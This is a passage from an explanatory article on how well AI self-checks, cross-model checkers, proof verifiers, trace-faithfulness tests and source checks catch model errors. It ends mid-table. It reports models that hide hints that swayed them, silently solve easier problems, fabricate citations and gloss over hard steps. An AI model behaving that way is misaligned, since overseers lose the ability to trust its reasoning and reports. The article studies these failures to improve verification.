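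Whether self-checking helps depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose from 17% to 43% because it started far below the 65% limit given by the formula. The larger one spoiled only 5%, but its accuracy fell by about one point because it started at 89%, just above its limit of 87%. The 17% looks very low for grade-school problems, though, so part of the smaller model's gain may have come from having a second pass in which to work through the problems at greater length.

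The wording of the revision prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, while prompts that forcefully told the model to switch answers made it change more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

A system can use a trained selector to predict which answers are worth revising. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while using a selector raised it to 86%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the selector left accuracy at 56%, whereas revising every answer would have raised it to 84%. Zhang treats the selector results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every selector was tested on fresh questions.

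Revision works best where checking is easy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only means going through the list. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong.

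The same model behaved quite differently on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, where revision made 77% of its right answers wrong and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Most of those right answers were probably guesses, and the model guessed again when it revised them. Its overall accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5%. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the study, gained little on the reasoning and knowledge tests, rising from 80.9% to 82.3% on one and from 34.2% to 35.4% on another.

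Strong models may gain less from checking their answers because they already revise within the reasoning trace. *First Try Matters* examined this revision in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, counting everything after the first complete answer as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

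The 2% figure understates the repair rate, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. If three quarters do, 2% of all reflections is 8% of those that follow a wrong answer. The count also leaves out any repairs the model makes before its first complete answer. Still, the gain is small for the computing it takes. Reflection seems to be more useful as training material. Models trained on traces with more reflection scored about four points higher, almost entirely because their first answers were better.

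### Asking for a verdict

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge their own answers in a fresh call. Six small open-weight models that read images answered questions from five medical-image datasets, such as where a finding lies or how many there are. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the share of wrong answers accepted was higher than the share of right answers rejected.

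The published averages imply that the models also accepted about 84% of their right answers, so f/t was roughly 0.87. Only 41% of the answers were right before the check, so at these rates it would lower the error rate from 59% to about 55%, which is hardly worth the extra call.

A lenient checker would accept many wrong answers from any source, so to test whether the models favoured their own, Jin and colleagues had all six judge 20,394 of their own and each other's wrong answers, without saying which model wrote each one. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. For a checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers, that would mean accepting about 70% to 90% of its own.

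This could reflect a general preference for familiar answers, right or wrong. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models' preference for their own answers was 7 points stronger on average when those answers were wrong. But the difference varied widely between models, and MedGemma, which had the odds ratio of 8.53, favoured its own right answers about as much as its own wrong ones. The finding that models accept their own errors more readily is well supported, but the explanation isn't settled.

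Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again mostly reproduced the error, so the models weren't just deferring to the answer in front of them. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original mistake or was compatible with it. When Jin and colleagues rescored 1,503 of these cases more strictly, only 8.3% of the new answers were right.

Making the models rely more on the image also helped little. Giving the checker a fact that settled the question did help. In a small experiment, the checker judged claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of centre, or above or below it. Its verdict was correct in 48% of attempts without help, 44% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% with the coordinate it needed.

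Jin and colleagues built a repair, MirageCheck, around this idea. The model answers again without its original answer in the input, and another call turns the difference between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. A separate call answers that question with neither answer in its input. A last call gets this observation and both answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. If it doesn't pick the original, the system withdraws its acceptance of that answer.

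MirageCheck lowered the average false acceptance rate to 39.5%. The paper reports an improvement of 14.6 points over the best earlier method, although the averages in its main results imply 19.4. Acceptance of right answers also fell, from about 84% to 62%. With 41% of answers right, residual error would be about 48%, which is better than 55% but still far too high for medical use. On the hardest dataset, the method was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

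The repair uses the same model and image throughout, so it adds no outside information. Its gain must come from evidence that the model did not use in its plain verdict, as we would expect from the reply to the information argument.

False acceptances do more harm when the verdict guides revision, because the system keeps the wrong answer. Over five rounds with the plain verdict, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it was 41.3% after revision, so MirageCheck prevented the decline but produced almost no overall gain.

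These figures probably overstate the problem for other tasks and larger models. In the same study, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones, and the models were small by current standards.

### Using a different model

If a model tends to accept its own mistakes, another model may catch more of them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of questions. Self-checking improved accuracy the least, checkers from the same family did slightly better, and checkers from other families did best. The gain was smaller when the generator and the checker gave more similar answers.

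A checker catches fewer errors when it shares the generator's mistakes. Suppose it accepts 90% of wrong answers that rest on a mistake it would make itself, and 20% of other wrong answers. If half of the generator's errors are of the first kind, the checker accepts 55% of wrong answers overall. If 80% of the generator's answers are right and the checker accepts 95% of those, about 13% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% if there were no shared mistakes.

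Shared mistakes may be only part of the explanation. Newer models may also gain little from a separate self-check because they have already done much of the same work while answering. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing from checking themselves, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, respectively. Older Llama and Qwen models did so in only 1% to 2%.

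Using a different model as the checker doesn't remove the problem, since different models can make the same mistakes, as Iyengar's eight did on MATH-500. Errors from stronger generators are also harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to spot, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Some of the drop may come from similarity between the two Qwen models, which the same company trained, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

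The study also found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When checkers rejected correct answers to hard problems, their own solutions contained a mistake 39% of the time. Checking this way loses the advantage of being easier than solving, because the checker has to solve the problem too.

### Training a model to check itself

The information argument applies to a model with fixed parameters, but developers can change them. If experts mark a model's mistakes and the developer trains on those marks, the model may later recognise similar mistakes without help. The experts' marks are a practical counterpart to the labelled falsehoods in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem.

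Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs. Before the training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in a single response tended to call it correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. Experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a checker to predict those scores. But a checker could give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws, so the team trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws were real and used its ratings as part of the checker's reward. The average quality of the checker's reports, as measured by that same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

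They then trained the generator to assess its own proofs honestly. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A fatally flawed proof could earn up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identified the flaw, and nothing if it rated the proof correct.

In the final system, one model wrote and checked all the proofs. It kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were complete. Experts then graded the proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. For the problems it fully solved, its proofs had passed all 64 checks. For the others, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

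This is the best evidence here that a self-check can work well, but it comes from only 24 competition problems across three contests, so it doesn't give a false acceptance rate that would apply elsewhere. The 64 checks also come from one model, so we can't multiply their error rates as if they were independent. A mistake the model reliably overlooks could pass all of them.

Training a model only to solve problems is a less dependable way to improve its checking than training it to judge solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then measured how accurately the models judged another model's solutions. Training to solve changed this accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest,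 while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. Training to judge also improved problem solving about as much as training to solve did, with much shorter traces. However, both methods improved checking almost equally in the largest model, so the difference may shrink with size.

### Results for recent frontier models

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could judge 888 university-level proofs written by language models. Experts had marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the errors. The last column of the table applies the residual error formula to a hypothetical set in which half the proofs are valid.

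| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Residual error if half the proofs are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% | 39% |

The best score for rejecting invalid proofs for the right reason was 55.8%. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections its explanation didn't match the experts' findings. A wrong explanation does no harm if the system only blocks bad proofs, but it matters more if the generator uses the explanation to revise its work.

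Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated checks by a smaller model had disagreed, so these rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs. Because the proofs came from a range of models, the test measures general checking skill, not any extra leniency a model may show towards its own errors.

On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but they tended to reject more valid proofs too. When GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it was nearly always because the model was too strict about minor omissions or notation.

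Training also helped here. Kong and colleagues took a 35-billion-parameter model that accepted 48% of invalid proofs and trained it on about 2,000 expert assessments, along with repaired proofs as examples of valid work. They then accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the system accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 15% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63% and 20%. If half the proofs were valid, the residual error would be 16% for the trained checker and 24% for GPT-5.5. The sample is small, but a specialised checker appears able to beat a much stronger general model.

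Newer models can be too strict rather than too lenient. In *VerifierBench* (October 2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.0. Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions (21% to 70% accepted) than at rejecting invalid ones (79% to 96% rejected). On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to fool them but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. An operator using such a check would release few wrong answers but would have to discard or redo most of the right ones.

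## What checking a reasoning trace establishes

Many checkers read the reasoning trace as well as the answer. Suppose a nurse asks a model whether a patient went over the daily limit on a drug's label, and the chart in the prompt lists three doses of 15 mg. The model writes: "The label limit is 40 mg a day; the patient took three doses of 15 mg; 45 exceeds 40; the limit was exceeded."

A checker can confirm most of this reasoning. The chart lists the doses, three times 15 is 45, 45 is more than 40, and the conclusion follows. But the label isn't in the prompt, so the model supplied the 40 mg from memory. If the label's limit is 60 mg, every step still passes and the answer is wrong. When the model rereads the trace, it can only check the 40 mg figure against the same memory that produced it.

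A step check can therefore remove only some of the errors. Suppose that in 100 such questions the model gets 8 wrong because it misremembers the label and 4 wrong because of a slip in the steps. Even a perfect step checker rejects only those 4 and accepts the other 96, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 12% to 8.3%.

### Four properties of a trace

People may take a passed check to mean any of four things:

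- Each step follows from what came before.
- The premises, which are the statements the trace starts from without deriving them, are true.
- The trace is faithful to how the model reached its answer.
- The conclusion addresses the question asked.

A trace can have any one of these properties without the other three, as the table shows. In each row, the label allows 60 mg a day and 20 mg per dose, and the nurse asks about the daily limit. She also says that the patient obviously overdid it, which sways the model.

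| Trace | The property it has | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The label allows 10 mg per dose; each dose was 15 mg; so each dose was too large." | The steps follow | The limit is wrong, the nurse asked about the daily total, and the trace omits her remark |
| "The label allows 60 mg a day; the patient took three doses of 15 mg; so each dose was too large." | The premises are true | A daily limit doesn't show that a single dose was too large, the nurse asked about the daily total, and the trace omits her remark |
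| "The nurse thinks the patient overdid it, and I recall a limit of 40 mg a day, which is right; so each dose was too large." | The trace is faithful | The limit is wrong, the conclusion doesn't follow, and the nurse asked about the daily total |
| "The label allows 40 mg a day; three doses of 15 mg make 35 mg; so the patient exceeded the daily limit." | The conclusion addresses the question | The limit and the sum are wrong, 35 is less than 40, and the trace omits the remark |

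The original dose trace has valid steps and a conclusion that addresses the question. A checker can't tell from its text whether the limit is right or whether the trace is faithful.

### Failures on the First Proof problems

Research mathematics provides real examples, because experts have explained where particular proofs go wrong. In February 2026, the mathematicians who set the ten FirstProof problems gave them to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) includes their comments on the results.

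One problem, from Martin Hairer, asks whether a probability measure used in quantum field theory keeps the same sets of probability zero after a shift by a smooth function. It does not. A model sometimes assumed that this measure has the same sets of probability zero as a simpler one, which is false in three dimensions, and validly deduced the wrong answer from that assumption. The dose trace failed in the same way, but here the false premise nearly implies the wrong answer by itself.

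*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures in these comments into four kinds. In two of them, the argument rests on unsupported premises. The paper calls Hairer's case "premise smuggling", which means asserting an important claim as background knowledge with no proof or source. The other kind, citation fabrication, means inventing the source. On a problem in algebraic topology, some runs cited lemmas that don't exist, and one invented a whole paper.

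In a silent reformulation, the model solves a different problem from the one posed and does not disclose the change. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, and ruled out defining the process by the formula for that distribution. The models often used a standard method that defines the process that way. In other runs, they replaced the polynomials in the question with related ones that already had a published solution. On a problem from Paul Nelson, some runs solved an easier version, and only some of their outputs disclosed this.

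In the last kind, the global conclusion does not follow from the local steps. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether certain surfaces with flat faces can always be smoothed. The models correctly smoothed the surface near each corner but failed to show that the local smoothings fit together. One proof relied on keeping the regions around the edges and the corners apart, although every edge ends at a corner.

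The mathematicians judged the proofs as arguments and did not need to know how the models had arrived at them, so none of these categories concerns faithfulness.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then audited eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, on three of the problems. None of the proofs was correct. The audit did not confirm any invented citations, but every proof relied on at least one important unjustified claim. An automatic audit searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a language model judged each sentence that contained one. All five claims flagged this way were real problems, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had mostly applied a real theorem or a familiar result where its conditions did not hold, without using any of the phrases that the automatic audit searched for.

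Eight proofs are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, and only one person did the manual audit. The citation check was also lenient, and once accepted a paper on gravitational waves as a match for a reference because an author's surname was the same.

Stronger systems made similar mistakes a few months later. In the second batch of problems, in June 2026, referees assessed 39 solutions from four systems. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the solutions tended to explain routine parts in great detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Some cited papers that do not contain the claimed result, even though several of the systems tried to check their citations. A checker that scores the share of steps that pass would give a high score to a proof that glosses over its hardest steps, because most of its steps are routine.

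Citations had improved by the third batch, in October. But reviewers still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, according to First Proof (2026), which runs the tests.

### Checking every step

One response is to make the checker justify each step instead of giving an overall impression. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an agent that does this. It splits a proof into small steps and marks each one "open". It then tries to write out each step in more detail, keeping three kinds of support apart:

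- statements from the proof itself, including assumptions still in force at that point
- results from outside the proof, each with its exact wording, a proof or precise source, and a note on why it applies
- trivial background, such as basic logic and algebra.

The agent marks a step "verified" only if the expanded version is complete and every outside result has support. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can state a specific error, which it then re-examines to see whether it is a quibble. The agent accepts a proof when every step is verified, and rejects one when it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five more rounds of work.

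The agent can search the web for outside results, so it tests some premises as well as the steps. Under the same rules, the first line of the dose trace would remain unverified until the agent found the label.

Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs of FirstProof problems, 11 of them valid and 10 invalid, and ran every method three times. The baselines used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Codex 5.4, which Sun's agent also used. A method got credit for an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and identified a faulty step.

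| Method | Valid proofs confirmed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's step-level agent | 8 | 10 |

All three ordinary checkers accepted a flawed Aletheia proof of the seventh problem and rejected some valid proofs. Sun's agent caught the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and gave the same verdicts in every run.

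The samples are far too small to show that the agent never accepts a bad proof. A checker that accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Repeated runs add little evidence because they used the same proofs. The agent and the sentence-by-sentence method each got 18 of 21 verdicts right. The agent caught one more invalid proof and confirmed one fewer valid one.

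The comparison is harder to interpret because Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 cases right with a single prompt to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussion of these problems, and discarded any of the agent's runs whose logs showed that it had come across such material. That may be the explanation, but a better prompt may also account for most of the improvement. Either way, the test doesn't show that the elaborate procedure is necessary.

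The agent failed to confirm three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. One relied on a group being linear, which specialists in that area take for granted but the general definition doesn't require. When Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, the agent accepted the proof. An equally strict checker might reject the dose trace because it never says that the three doses fell on the same day. That objection would sometimes be a quibble and sometimes reveal the mistake.

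In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) made the opposite trade-off. They assume experts will read whatever passes, and that losing a rare valid proof is worse than reading some bad ones. Their system, OSVerify, repeatedly divides a proof into smaller parts and asks a model to propose errors in each part. A separate call then judges whether each proposed error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. They reason that judging one specific objection is easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes.

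Using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected no more than 5% of valid proofs. On a test set based on FirstProof, the system then rejected 58% of the invalid ones, compared with 36% for a vote among repeated verdicts on the whole proof. If one proof in ten were valid, experts would have to read about five proofs for each valid one they found, instead of seven with the vote. About 80% of the accepted proofs would still be wrong, so the system could save experts time but not replace their review. Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on the same proofs they used to report the results, so the system may do worse on new ones.

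OSVerify also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. This is good evidence that a detailed search can find errors that earlier checks missed, but it doesn't show how many remain.

### Is the trace faithful?

Step checks assess the written argument, but they don't establish whether that argument produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through it. If some of that influence bypasses the trace, the trace is unfaithful and may look plausible without representing how the model reached its answer.

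In the most common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one option. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's stated opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than model size did.

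These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on which text the checker reads. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answer texts. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, though answer texts may also omit acknowledgments because they're shorter. A checker that reads only the answer text will miss most of the acknowledgments.

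Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the problem in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. They put each question ten times to each of 15 frontier models of the time and to one model that had only been pretrained. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question.

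Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, for instance by comparing hemispheres. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one trace, the reason given was that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another. Either trace looks plausible alone, and the inconsistency is visible only when we compare them.

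The rates ranged from 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These rates are low for the best models, but the criteria were strict and the questions were simple comparisons. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the results could also arise because the wording of a question changes which facts the model recalls, but they found signs of the bias in the model's internal state before the reasoning began.

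Other experiments measured how much the answer depends on the trace. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the trace could. Stopping the trace as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions it cut token use by at most 30%, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer as they wrote.

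Traces can also change a model's answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used requests for which three models included an expected item in over 99% of their responses. When the researchers inserted text into the trace to steer the models away from that item, it appeared in under 15% of responses from the Qwen models and in 26% or 44% of those from DeepSeek-R1, depending on the hint. The experiment does not show that an ordinary trace includes everything that influenced the answer.

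The evidence suggests that traces matter most on questions a model can't answer without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work with the same finding. If a model recalls a drug's limit, correctly or not, the dose question is easy for it, so its answer may well be fixed before it writes the trace.

An unfaithful trace isn't necessarily wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how unfaithful a trace was and whether the answer was correct. But unfaithfulness can hide errors from a step checker. In some of Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film, so that the same answer came out both times. A model swayed by the nurse's remark could likewise recall a limit of 40 mg because that makes her right. The arithmetic would then be correct, and a check of the trace alone wouldn't reveal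 the remark's influence.

### Judging the trace as an argument

If a reasoning trace's premises are true, each step follows and the conclusion answers the question, then the answer is right, even if the trace isn't faithful to how the model reached it. A referee can likewise check a proof without knowing how the mathematician found the theorem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between faithfulness and validity. A trace can accurately reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect, so the paper recommends checking validity mechanically where possible.

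A reasoning trace can reach a correct answer through invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. The program tests whether each quantity was defined earlier, whether each step uses the right quantities, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the trace ends with the quantity asked for.

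For example, one problem requires adding the numbers of two kinds of organ in a manatee. Each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and each marsh happens to have 21 manatees. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the right total through an invalid step.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on correct traces only. On problems like those in training, right answers almost always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, the models got 58% right, and 31.6% of those right answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities.

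A system that released only answers with valid traces would therefore have rejected nearly a third of the right answers to the hardest problems. Checking only form and arithmetic would have rejected fewer right answers, because it would have missed most of the invalid steps.

In a more extreme test, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. These models never produced a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, mostly the short ones. The results may not carry over to large models, and the researchers stress that they didn't measure faithfulness. An invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

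The reply also depends on the checker actually testing the premises, the steps and the question. Most language-model checkers give a fallible judgment instead, and a trace written to justify an answer may be especially likely to be approved. If the same model wrote the trace and checks it, it may repeat its mistake. A program can check formal steps far more reliably, but it still has to be given the premises.

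A good argument for one answer also doesn't show that the model will handle the next question well, because something other than that argument may have produced the answer. Faithfulness matters directly when an operator wants to know why a model gave its answer, for instance whether the nurse's remark swayed it.

If the nurse only wants to know whether the patient exceeded the limit, it doesn't matter whether the model calculated before or after deciding on its answer. If the limit on the label is 40 mg and the doses fell on one day, the trace proves that the patient exceeded it. Someone or something still has to read the label to confirm the limit.

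## What checking claims against sources establishes

A source check compares the claims in an answer with documents or data from outside the model, so it can catch errors the model makes consistently, such as a drug limit it always misremembers. But the check takes several steps, any of which can miss an error, and a claim that passes may still be false or misleading.

Suppose the model's output to the nurse is "The usual adult limit on the label is 60 mg a day, and the patient took 45 mg." Both statements are true and supported by the label and the chart. But the label also sets a limit of 30 mg for people with kidney disease, which this patient has.

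### From an answer to a verdict

The system first splits the answer into claims it can check separately. Here it should produce two, one about the usual adult limit and one about the amount the patient took. If it drops the word "usual", it will check a different claim. It will probably also miss the nurse's likely conclusion that this patient stayed within the limit, because the answer never states it. Kekatos and colleagues note that existing software can replace a word such as "it" with the name of the drug, but doesn't determine which people, period or measure a claim covers. In the 121 works they reviewed, they found no formal specification of how to put a claim into checkable form.

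Claims missed when the output is split into claims are released unchecked. Suppose 10% of claims are false, and the checker accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If it checks every claim, 0.6% of the released claims are false. If the splitting misses a tenth of both the true and the false claims, and the system releases them anyway, the figure rises to 1.7%.

The system then looks for evidence, either on the pages the answer cites or through a new search. It may find an extract that includes the 60 mg limit but leaves out the line about kidney disease, or it may find the label of a different product. Even when a good source exists, the system may not find or use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Several of the chatbots gave misinformation even after the charity had written about those claims.

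Evidence can also be distorted between the source and the final answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems that use some model calls to search, others to take notes and one to write the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts copied from single pages had lost context they needed. When a call summarised all the pages from a search, 62.0% of its sentences had an unsupported statement or a missing citation. The call that wrote the final reports introduced 84.7% of their errors. Telling that call to avoid uncited material and giving it the original extracts instead of notes raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points. A checker should compare the final text with the original pages, because the notes may already be wrong.

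Next, a language model usually judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The verdict can depend on which model is used. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The main audit, which used a GLM model as the judge, found that 37.4% of the papers supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it. The share that did not support the claim fell to 10.6% when Claude Opus was the judge.

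Finally, the system has to decide whether to trust the source. Kekatos and colleagues cite a study which found that American fact-checkers judge whether a claim is true by how well it fits a web of accepted sources, rather than by comparing it directly with the world. Automatic checks do the same, so they inherit the sources' mistakes. The label may be out of date if the manufacturer replaced it last month. Published papers can also be wrong. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that systematic reviews have found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journal articles.

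A second source helps only if it is independent of the first, because two websites may have copied the same mistake. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) therefore scores whether each core claim has a relevant citation separately from whether independent sources support it. It also has separate scores for how the answer handles conflicts between sources and whether the claim goes further than the evidence.

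### Existence, support, truth and completeness

A passed source check can mean that the source exists, that it supports the claim, that the claim is true, or that the answer omits nothing that would change its meaning. Aletheia, a mathematical research system, got better at citing sources that exist but still cited sources that did not support its claims.

Feng and colleagues found that the underlying model often invented citations when it had no tools. In one answer about knots, it cited a nonexistent paper by Livingston and Naik, giving a journal, volume and page numbers. Internet access alone wasn't enough to fix this. After extensive training in using search and browsing, the model invented far fewer titles and authors, and its remaining citation errors were subtler.

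In one of these errors, the model cited "a classical result by Galambos (1976)" that, for almost all whole numbers, if the prime factors are listed from smallest to largest, every factor after some fixed position is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. Galambos published "The sequences of prime divisors of integers" that year, but the paper doesn't contain this result. A program that looked up the reference would have found a real paper on the right subject, so discovering the error required reading the paper.

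A failed citation doesn't prove that a claim is false, because the result may be true and appear elsewhere. Here, though, a short calculation that needs no source shows that the claim is false as worded. Suppose the fixed position is the third. Every multiple of 210 has 2, 3, 5 and 7 as its first four prime factors, and 7 is smaller than 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. So at least one in every 210 numbers is an exception, whereas "almost all" requires the share of exceptions to shrink to zero. The same argument works for any other fixed position, with the product of a different number of primes in place of 210.

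Conversely, a source can support a false claim. If the nurse's system reads an old label, it can quote the label's limit exactly and still give the wrong limit.

Completeness is harder to check, because the system has to look for something the answer doesn't contain. In the dose example, it would have to search for exceptions to the usual limit and compare them with the patient's chart. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, consider answers that cite a supporting passage but omit a relationship that changes how we should read it, such as a manufacturer's funding of a drug trial. When evidence is missing, their procedure leaves the case unresolved instead of assuming the source is independent. They tested only whether software followed the procedure on artificial records, so we don't know how well it would find real omissions.

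### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

An early test of commercial tools showed how much a vendor's promise depends on which of these results it covers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Like its competitors, the tool used retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the question.

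In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't choose them based on the results. Some came from bar exams, and others involved overturned cases, differences between courts or false premises.

Graders with legal expertise marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a key claim. They marked it as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations, even if it didn't address the whole question. They marked refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. An independent grader agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

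| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
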